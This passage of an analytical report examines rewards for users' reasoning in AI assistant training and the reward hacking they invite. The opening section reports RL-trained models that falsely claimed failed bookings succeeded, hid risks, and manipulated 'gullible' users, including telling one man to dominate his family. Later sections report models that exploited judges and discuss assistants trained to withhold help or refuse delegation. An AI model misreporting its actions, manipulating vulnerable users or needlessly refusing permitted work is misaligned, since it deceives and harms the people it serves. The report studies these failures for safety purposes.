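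Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use when users wanted to hear that it was fine. When a booking tool failed, the model claimed to have made the booking, since the simulated user couldn't see the error. When users were undecided about doing something harmful, the model left out the risks, because users who went ahead gave better ratings later.

The researchers had designed these users to reward bad replies, so they also tested a more realistic mix. In conversations resembling therapy, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful validation. The model, which could see notes on each user's character, learned to behave harmfully with that 2 percent and normally with the rest. In one pair of conversations, the same man admits shouting at his staff and wife. When the notes describe him as independent, the model encourages him to explore the causes of his anger,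 but when they describe him as gullible, it blames his family and staff and tells him to dominate them.

Notes that call a user gullible make exploitable users unusually easy to identify. In follow-up tests where half the users were exploitable, the model could also learn to identify them from arbitrary traits, subtle differences in the opening message or their behaviour in a second turn, though this was sometimes harder. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem. When 2 percent of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no worse on these tests than the original.

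Later work supports some of these findings. Han and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues found reward hacking with real users, although their examples don't involve vulnerable people. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trains agents on tasks that a program can check, found that a policy can exploit the habits of one simulated user. When that user behaved very predictably, the training reward rose while performance with a different simulated user fell.

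A reward for users' reasoning creates a similar incentive because it also depends on what the user does. The policy can raise it by writing a better reply or by influencing the user in some other way. Thumbs-up ratings are easier to get from users who are easy to flatter. High reasoning scores would come more easily from users who answer every question or argue when provoked, and perhaps from those who write at length because they are lonely or anxious. Someone who has decided to leave a job may write only "thanks", while someone still in doubt may write three careful paragraphs, so training would reward the policy for making the first person doubt the decision again.

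This is a prediction, and the incentive may be weaker than with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Writing an argument takes more effort than clicking a button, so users may be harder to push into writing one. Simulated users don't get tired, though, so training with them could hide that resistance.

### Penalties and judges

Near the end of training, Dynalize's benchmark score was 0.45 points higher than the score from training without penalties. Stopping the unpenalized run at its best point would have closed 0.30 points of that gap. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by stopping at the right time, but would need an independent test of quality to know when that is.

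Penalties can also miss rare behaviour. Dynalize samples replies from 16 conversations at a time, and a flaw must appear in at least two of them to count. If a policy mistreats 2 percent of users, each sample has about a 4 percent chance of including at least two conversations with those users. Over the 40 checks in a full run, the chance of this happening at least once rises to about 80 percent if the behaviour is there from the start. The language model would still have to recognize the behaviour as a flaw that the reward encourages.

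Correcting the reward model worked less well. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs of replies illustrating the known flaws to the original 30,000 training examples. Training with the new reward model still raised the reward and lowered the benchmark score. Most of the patterns were new, but stacked questions appeared again.

Retraining the judge throughout training may work better than retraining it once. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains simulated users against a judge that is itself trained to distinguish their messages from real ones. A judge trained only once could make the simulated users less natural, and updating it during training prevented this. But that judge had real messages for comparison, and there is no equally simple standard for judging reasoning.

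Fixed rules can block particular strategies. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025) describes one of the few rewards that score the student's own replies, for critical thinking and for connecting and transferring ideas. It also penalizes tutors for direct answers, false statements and rule violations. The penalty for false statements should discourage tutors from planting errors, but the penalty for direct answers could encourage them to withhold answers. Such rules also don't always work. In the ablation by Macina and colleagues, checks on the tutor halved the share of conversations in which it gave away the solution, to 31 percent.

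Williams and colleagues used a stronger language model to remove harmful conversations from the positive examples. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking tests, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it told one film fan that subtitles could be tiring. Ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

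A model can learn to win a judge's approval for wrong answers even when the reward averages several of the judge's votes. This happened in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge and averaged eight votes for each answer. Adding a critic that argued against each answer kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. It also raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for training with the answer key.

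The critic also needed a cap on length. Without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. A critic could also help score users' reasoning, for instance by pointing out that a user has only repeated the assistant's explanation. But users' reasoning has no answer key like the one that showed whether the critic was helping in mathematics.

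### Limits on drift and tests with people

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

reward − β × drift.

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Han and colleagues used such a penalty and still got the repeated goodbyes. Baldo and colleagues also used a penalty of this kind in the runs that went wrong. The penalty did not prevent the hacking in either study. It may have slowed it, but neither study compared training with and without the penalty.

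The formula suggests that a limit on drift would restrain planted errors far more than constant questions. If the starting model shows some habit in a share p of its replies, making the habit universal while changing nothing else adds log₂(1/p) bits of drift per reply. If the model already ends half its replies with a question, doing so every time adds 1 bit. If it makes an obvious factual error in 1 reply in 1,000, doing that every time adds about 10 bits.

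More varied simulated users help somewhat. In *LOGIGEN*, making the simulated user's replies more random lowered the training reward, but performance with a different simulated user stayed stable or improved. *MIMESIS* (2026) tests its agents with nine simulated users, but cautions that these users may share biases and that nobody has tested whether the results carry over to people. Its measures don't cover users' autonomy.

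Tests with people are the most direct check, provided they measure something other than the reward. Meta's live test found more hearts, which the training had aimed for. Cursor also checks how many of Composer's edits stay in users' code, and it discovered that the model was asking too many questions by tracking how often it made edits. For a reasoning score, the equivalent would be to measure what people can do unaided later and how often they give up on a conversation.

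Even a good test can miss harm to a small group. If 2 percent of users score 30 percentage points lower on the later test and nobody else is affected, the average falls by only 0.6 points, and a trial with 1,000 people would include about 20 of those users. A developer could look for such cases more directly by comparing the model's replies to the same message with different notes about the user, as in the example of the angry husband.

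## What it costs users who want the task done, and designs that limit the cost

Training an assistant on a score for its users' reasoning would hurt some users even if the score were perfectly accurate. Many people use an assistant because they don't want to do some of the thinking themselves. A programmer who needs a configuration file might wait longer for it, or get a worse one, because the assistant gave them mental exercise they hadn't asked for. Developers can limit this harm in several ways, one of which is to keep the score out of training altogether.

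### Training that treats the user's effort as a cost

Some developers already reward assistants for reducing users' effort. COLLABLLM did this by penalizing the amount of text that users have to read and write. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to correct its mistakes before the user has to point them out. On each turn, the assistant asks a question, writes a draft or submits its latest draft as final. Whenever it writes a draft, it also predicts the user's reply. If it predicts dissatisfaction, it revises the draft, up to three times, before showing it. During training, a simulated user reacts to every draft, including the discarded ones, and the assistant learns to predict those reactions.

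The reward for a conversation is

R = task score − 0.01 × effort,

effort = 0.5 × turns + 0.1 × length of the user's messages + 0.4 × length of the assistant's visible messages.

Each part of the effort formula is expressed as a share of a maximum, from 0 to 1. The table compares the method with ordinary GRPO training on the same reward and with two reduced versions of the method. The task columns give the percentage of mathematics problems solved, the percentage of tests that programs passed, and the overlap, scored out of 100, between a document and a reference article.

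| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Writing | User replies, coding | User replies, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 | not compared | not compared |
| Complete method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Without the effort penalty | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Without learning to predict replies | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 | 2.8 | 4.7 |

Learning to predict users' replies raised task scores and reduced how often users had to reply. Adding the effort penalty further reduced replies in coding and writing, but the version without it had higher task scores in all three subjects. The score differences are small compared with their uncertainty, so the penalty may have lowered scores little or not at all.

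A low count of user messages can also be a sign of failure. The model from ordinary GRPO training ended its coding and writing conversations after the first program or draft. Its users made less effort because they had no chance to object. When its first program failed a test, its average score stayed at 30 percent, while the complete method ended at 46 percent in such cases.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether asking more questions would help, by adding a bonus for varying the choice between asking, drafting and submitting. The bonus made the assistant ask more often, but the task score fell in all three subjects. This suggests that a developer can't improve the work just by making an assistant ask more. It doesn't show that well-chosen questions do harm, because the bonus rewarded variety rather than good questions.

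The conflict with a reward for generative activity is clearest when the method works. Suppose a user would have written, "The second paragraph misses the point, because my readers already know this." The assistant predicts the objection and fixes the paragraph, and the user accepts the first draft they see. This raises the score under Zeng and colleagues' reward but would lower it under a reward for the user's reasoning. No experiment has shown which is better for real people. Zeng and colleagues used only simulated users, and they call a study with humans the most important next step.

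### How a worse answer can win

A developer could combine the two aims by rewarding Q + w·Φ, where Q is the quality of the finished work, Φ is the score for the user's activity and w is the weight given to that score. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Reply A is a complete letter, and the tenant answers, "Thanks, sending it." In reply B, the assistant asks the tenant to set out the complaint first, and the letter they produce together is somewhat worse.

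| | Quality of the letter (Q) | User's activity (Φ) | Reward | Reward if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: writes the letter | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 + 0.1w | 0.95 |
| B: asks the tenant to start | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 + 0.6w | 1.00 |

Reply B scores higher once w is above 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. In general, the worse answer scores higher when w is larger than the loss in quality divided by the gain in activity.

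Even a tiny weight can have a large effect when the answers are equally good. Suppose four attempts all end in a letter of quality 0.9, but the tenant's activity is 0.1 in two of them and 0.6 in the other two. With w = 0.01, the rewards are 0.901, 0.901, 0.906 and 0.906. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, exactly as they would be with w = 1. Training would push the assistant to make tenants write more for the same letter. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues' effort penalty alone determines the advantages whenever every attempt solves the problem.

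### The paternalism argument

The tenant might object to reply B even if the letter turned out just as well, because they had asked for something else. The objection can be set out as an argument:

1. Choosing to delegate a task is an exercise of autonomy.
2. A reward for users' own activity trains the assistant to discourage this choice.
3. Discouraging an autonomous choice reduces a person's autonomy.
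4. So a reward meant to support autonomy can reduce it.

The first premise is hard to deny for a task like the letter. Lillehammer notes in *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case* that much recent work treats autonomy as being the "primary judge and executor" of how one's life goes. On this view, autonomy can also limit what others may do to a person without consent. The tenant has judged that the boiler needs a letter and that somebody else should write it. Even on the sourcehood account, the decision to delegate is the tenant's own. The premise is weaker when someone delegates a decision about how to live, such as whether to leave a partner.

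The second premise follows from the calculation above whenever the weight is large enough or the answers are equally good. The third premise is too strong as stated. An assistant that asks, "Would you like to try the first sentence?" and writes the letter when the tenant says no only makes them send one extra message, whereas one that refuses to write the letter takes that option away. But the score doesn't distinguish an invitation from a refusal. Training favours whichever gets the tenant to write more, which will often be the refusal because people can decline an invitation.

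A defender of the reward could answer that people regret some of their choices. How far this helps depends on why paternalism is wrong. *Autonomy Consequentialism* distinguishes deferring to what a person ultimately prefers from deferring to their right to make imprudent choices. A student who has every exercise done for them and then fails the exam may have acted against their own ultimate preferences, so an assistant that defers to those preferences can take likely regret into account, but one that defers to the right to choose imprudently cannot. Even where regret counts, the assistant would need to know who will regret what, and a transcript rarely shows this. The tenant may equally regret spending an evening on a letter that came out worse. Regret therefore supports holding back when it is predictable, but gives little support to a reward that applies to everyone.

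The reply about unnoticed loss of skill is stronger, because people can't weigh a loss they don't know about when deciding what to delegate. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted use of ChatGPT. The students did worse on a later exam without it and hadn't noticed the decline. In another study, experienced doctors found fewer growths during colonoscopies without AI after months of working with it. But the obvious remedy is to tell users about these effects. If the student then still wants the answer, or the tenant doesn't care about getting better at letters, the assistant can no longer justify holding back on the grounds that they don't know the risk.

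The best defense of withholding answers applies only to users who state a goal in advance. Suppose a student writes in September, "Don't give me answers, I have to pass this exam in January," and in November types, "Just tell me." An assistant that holds back is enforcing the student's earlier choice over the later one, rather than imposing the developer's view. It still has to decide which choice should win, because the student may be tired and about to give in, or may have worked out the answer and want to check it. Letting the student decide in September how firm the assistant should be, and how to cancel the arrangement, would settle most of these cases.

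On an AI safety forum, one participant asked why anyone should impose autonomy on people who don't value it. They argued that an AI that had correctly learned people's values would respect the autonomy of those who cared about it and have no reason to press it on the rest. Another participant replied that the AI may have learned those values wrongly, and that requiring people to understand their requests protects against this error. It also protects against an AI that changes people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, since that usually involves fooling them.

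This answer justifies autonomy as a safeguard, but not rewarding an assistant for its user's reasoning. The tenant understands what they have asked for, and an assistant that writes the letter isn't fooling them. If anything, the argument counts against the reward, because a score for users' activity is a guess about what is good for them, and a safeguard against wrong guesses would let the tenant overrule that guess.

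### What people want to hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how often such a reward would conflict with what people want. It surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about tasks in nine areas of life. Each person read one randomly chosen scenario per area, such as booking a trip or coping with distress, and rated how much of the task they would want a capable AI to do, from none (0) to all of it (4).

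On a five-step scale, people wanted to hand over most in travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37), and least in mental health and emotional support (1.51). Across all areas, 41 percent of answers were "a lot" or "the entire amount" and 16 percent were "none", but in mental health 32 percent were "none". Worry that life would be less exciting or fulfilling if an AI did the task was weakly associated with wanting to hand over less of it. The difference between "not at all worried" and "extremely worried" corresponded to about 0.3 points. Trust in the AI had a much stronger association, about 0.5 points for each step of trust.

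Learning had the smallest share of "none" answers of any area, at just under 10 percent, which is surprising because it's where delegation seems most likely to defeat the purpose. But this doesn't show that learners want to be given the answers, since the question may have meant something different for learning. One person wanted a language program to adapt to their level and track their progress, which leaves the learning to them. People also thought learning needed slightly more collaboration with the AI than the average task.

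Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some AI involvement how the AI should do the task. They conclude from the answers that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. One participant, for example, wanted the AI to find appointment times but ask for approval before confirming one. Only 8.8 percent of the usable answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did. More participants may have wanted this, since nobody had prompted them to mention approval, but the answers give only limited support for the conclusion.

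Keeping the final say is also different from doing the reasoning. A traveller who reads a proposed itinerary and clicks "book" has kept control of the decision, but would get almost no credit for generative activity. A reward based on what these participants described would protect the user's chance to approve important steps, and would apply differently to booking a flight than to writing to a grieving friend. Most participants already used AI often, though, and the scenarios were hypothetical, so people might draw the line elsewhere after an assistant had booked them the wrong flight.

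### Students under supervision

Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, gave 18 graduate students ChatGPT with a browser extension called ChatWise. The extension reads each prompt and gives advice about how the student is delegating, meant to encourage reflection. It doesn't change ChatGPT's replies. The students solved programming problems or reviewed a research paper, then discussed the tool and designed improvements.

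Some students liked it, and one said it helped them "snap out of autopilot mode". Students often followed its suggestions when they were clarifying a task or describing their own approach, but bypassed the suggestions when they wanted complete code, a full draft or a change of wording.

The most serious complaints were about tasks that students thought they could legitimately delegate. One had already solved the programming problem and wanted ChatGPT only to fix a small formatting error, but still got a red warning about asking for direct help. Another followed the advice to break a problem into smaller steps, and ChatWise flagged the smaller requests too. An experienced programmer didn't want to explain basic concepts in a prompt just to show they understood them.

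These mistakes matter for a reward because a user-side score would often make them too. The student with the formatting error had done the thinking before writing to ChatGPT, so the chat contained only the part they delegated. The students could ignore ChatWise because ChatGPT still answered them, but in training, a similar misjudgement would push the assistant itself to resist such requests from all users.

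They disagreed about when the tool should give advice. Several said they had little reason to reflect once ChatGPT had given them a finished solution, and 10 of their 17 individual designs showed the advice before the user sent the prompt. Others wanted to improve their understanding over several messages, with earlier advice still available. Fan and colleagues conclude that students should be able to contest the tool's judgements and control when they reflect. The study shows how a tool meant to protect people's agency can also reduce it, though the participants were few and had backgrounds in subjects such as AI and interface design, so their complaints may not be typical.

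### Applying the score only where someone wants to learn

The simplest way to avoid imposing effort is to use the score only in conversations where the user has asked to learn:

R = Q + g·w·Φ,

where g is 1 if the user has switched on a learning mode and 0 otherwise. The tenant's letter would then be judged on quality alone. Maier and colleagues name ChatGPT Study Mode, Gemini Guided Learning and Claude Learning Mode as commercial learning modes, and describe them as emphasizing guiding questions and support for learners' reasoning. This describes how the modes respond. It doesn't indicate whether any developer has trained one on a score for users' reasoning.

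A developer might prefer to let the assistant guess who wants to learn, since many people won't look for a special mode, but wrong guesses do considerable harm. Suppose that withholding an answer gives a learner a net benefit of 0.1 and anyone else a net loss of 0.2. The assistant should then withhold it only if the user is more than two-thirds likely to want to learn. If only a third of users want to learn, withholding answers from everyone produces an average net loss of 0.1 per conversation.

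Asking users to choose largely answers the paternalism argument, but it doesn't help people whose skills decline without their noticing, since they see no reason to switch the mode on. Those who switch it on can switch it off as soon as it annoys them. Maier and colleagues cite research in which students got around such limits when an unrestricted assistant was available. They also cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system.

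A single mode for a whole conversation also doesn't fit users who want to think through some parts of a task and have the assistant do others. A statistics student may want to work out why a test gives a certain result but have the assistant write the code for the chart. Even within a mode meant to support the user's thinking, training can reward the policy for asking too many questions or requesting explanations that add nothing, so the developer still needs a valid score and checks for reward hacking.

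### A floor instead of a maximum

Even a learner doesn't need as much visible reasoning as possible. The developer could instead require a minimum and otherwise train for good work:

maximize E[Q] subject to E[Φ] ≥ F,

where F is the floor and the averages are over the conversations to which it applies. Training can approximate this with the reward Q + λ·Φ, adjusting λ after each batch of conversations:

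new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (F − average Φ)).

If the average falls below the floor, λ rises and the user's activity counts for more. Once the average is above the floor, λ falls, and when it reaches zero the score stops influencing training. In the mathematics tutors described earlier, λ was instead a fixed penalty for rejected lessons.

In the letter example, with a fixed weight above 0.4, the best policy always uses reply B, and the average quality is 0.7. With a floor of 0.3, the policy needs reply B in only 40 percent of conversations, because 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the average quality is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.82. The floor therefore reduces the loss in quality from 0.2 to 0.08, and the policy earns no extra reward for pushing users further.

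But the average says nothing about which users do the extra work. The policy could meet the floor by questioning the 40 percent who answer most dutifully and leaving everybody else alone. A floor for each conversation would prevent this:

R = Q − k × max(0, F − Φ),

where k is the price of falling short. With F = 0.3, reply A falls short by 0.2, so reply B wins if k is above 1. This version spreads the work more evenly, but it also penalizes every short, sensible exchange. The expert who asks for a configuration file and checks it would again be a problem, unless the floor applied only in a learning mode.

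The developer could also set the floor on the quality of the work and maximize the user's activity subject to that floor. If the letters had to average at least 0.85, the policy could use reply B in at most a quarter of conversations. This design caps the loss to users directly and may suit a learning mode better, but it again rewards the policy for every extra bit of reasoning it draws out of the user.

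These designs limit the score's influence but don't make it more accurate. A user who restates the assistant's explanation may meet the floor as easily as one who works out something new. It is also unclear how to choose F, since nobody knows how much visible reasoning is enough to protect a skill. Nobody appears to have tested these proposals with a score for users' reasoning.

### A price for each intervention

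A floor on the total doesn't help an assistant decide whether a particular question is worth asking. *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy, 2026) treats clarification, verification, challenge, redirection and refusal as separate actions that a policy should choose among based on their expected effects on later beliefs, commitments and uncertainty, as well as immediate reward. The paper proposes several ways to train for this, including reward shaping and comparisons within a group of attempts. Its proposed evaluation criteria include how well a model repairs contradictions and whether its refusals are proportionate.

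A much simpler rule shows what pricing an intervention involves. The assistant should interrupt if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the interruption prevents an error, L is the loss the error would cause and c is the cost to the user. Suppose the tenant hasn't said when the boiler broke. If leaving out the date would cost 0.5 and answering a question costs 0.02, the question is worth asking when it has more than a 4 percent chance of preventing the omission. A second question with a 1 percent chance would prevent an expected loss of only 0.005, so the assistant should skip it. Charging for each question in this way removes much of the incentive to stack them.

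The rule works when a question improves the letter. A question that only makes the tenant think prevents no error in the letter, so the developer would have to assign a value to the thinking itself. That value is the weight w again, and there is the same disagreement about who gets to set it. The burden of answering also varies between people. It may be trivial for a student at a desk but a nuisance for somebody typing on a phone at work. An assistant trained to estimate p can also overestimate it, so a developer would have to check how often its questions changed the result.

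### Showing the score to the user

A developer can also leave the assistant's training alone and give the information to the user. Maier and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 704 adults in Britain. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then did six new ones without help. They knew beforehand that the test would be unaided. By default, the assistant explained how to approach a problem, and it gave a complete answer only if the participant explicitly asked for one.

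The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One had no AI, and another had the assistant alone. A third had the assistant and metacognitive feedback, which is meant to make people think about their own thinking. After each problem, a language model described how the participant had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to notice next time. A bar showed where the problem fell between "All with you" and "Mostly the assistant". The feedback included no advice on how much help to ask for.

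The fourth group got points instead. A right answer earned 10 points if the participant had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. The fifth group got both feedback and points.

| Group | Practice problems with a complete answer requested | Right answers on the test | Used the assistant at least once | Mental effort during practice (out of 9) |
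|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | – | 7.63 |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% | 69% | 7.55 |
| Feedback | 13% | 67% | 67% | 7.24 |
| Points | 15% | 58% | 61% | 7.84 |
| Feedback and points | 10% | 64% | 53% | 7.51 |

The practice figures exclude the first problem because nobody had received feedback yet. The odds of requesting a complete answer were about half as high in the two groups that got feedback as in the two assistant groups that didn't (odds ratio 0.47, 95 percent interval 0.22 to 1.00). Their odds of a right answer on the test were 1.51 times as high (95 percent interval 0.98 to 2.33). Both effects passed the researchers' preregistered significance tests, but those tests covered only effects in the predicted direction. The interval for the test result just includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the improvement needs replication.

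People who got feedback did no better than those who had practised without AI. At best, the feedback seems to have prevented a loss that was small and not statistically significant in this experiment. Fewer than 40 percent of the group with the assistant alone ever asked for a complete answer, whereas most of the AI group in the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues mainly asked for answers. This is probably partly because the assistant used by Maier and colleagues didn't volunteer complete answers. That default may deserve as much attention as the feedback, but they didn't compare it with an assistant that answers immediately.

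The feedback seems to have worked mainly by reducing repeated requests for complete answers. About as many people asked for at least one complete answer with feedback as with the assistant alone. But after requesting one, participants who got feedback requested another on the next problem 56 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for those who got none. They didn't become measurably better at judging what they knew, so it's unclear whether the feedback improved their self-knowledge or just made them reluctant to ask again. The feedback also combined several elements, and the experiment can't show which mattered.

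The points seem to have discouraged use of the assistant in general without helping people use it well, which is a warning for anyone who wants to penalize delegation. They reduced overall use, perhaps including requests for guidance, but had no significant effect on requests for complete answers. Test performance was, if anything, worse. Participants in the points group also reported more mental effort than those in the feedback group, during both practice and the test. The points had no cash value, which made them a weak incentive, and a stronger one might work differently.

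Feedback has the advantage that users can still get the answer. The ratings show no sign that feedback made practice feel harder, although reading a comment after every problem takes time. Maier and colleagues suggest that general assistants could provide such feedback by default. For instance, an assistant might mention that it has just solved the user's fifth calculus problem of the same kind this week, and offer practice on the step the user keeps asking it to do.

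That suggestion goes well beyond the evidence. The participants were practising a skill and knew that a test would follow immediately, so the results don't show whether the benefit lasts or how someone who needs a letter would react. A weekly count of delegated letters could feel like a reprimand to someone who doesn't want to write them. A program can also misread how someone is working, as the complaints about ChatWise show. Letting users correct the feedback or turn it off would help with both problems, although the people who delegate most may be the first to turn it off.

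Because the assistant isn't trained on the score, it has no incentive to raise the score by withholding help or provoking arguments. That protection ends if the developer starts using the score in training. If the assistant were rewarded for feedback that led users to delegate less, for example, the messages that earned the most reward might be those that made users feel guilty about asking for help.
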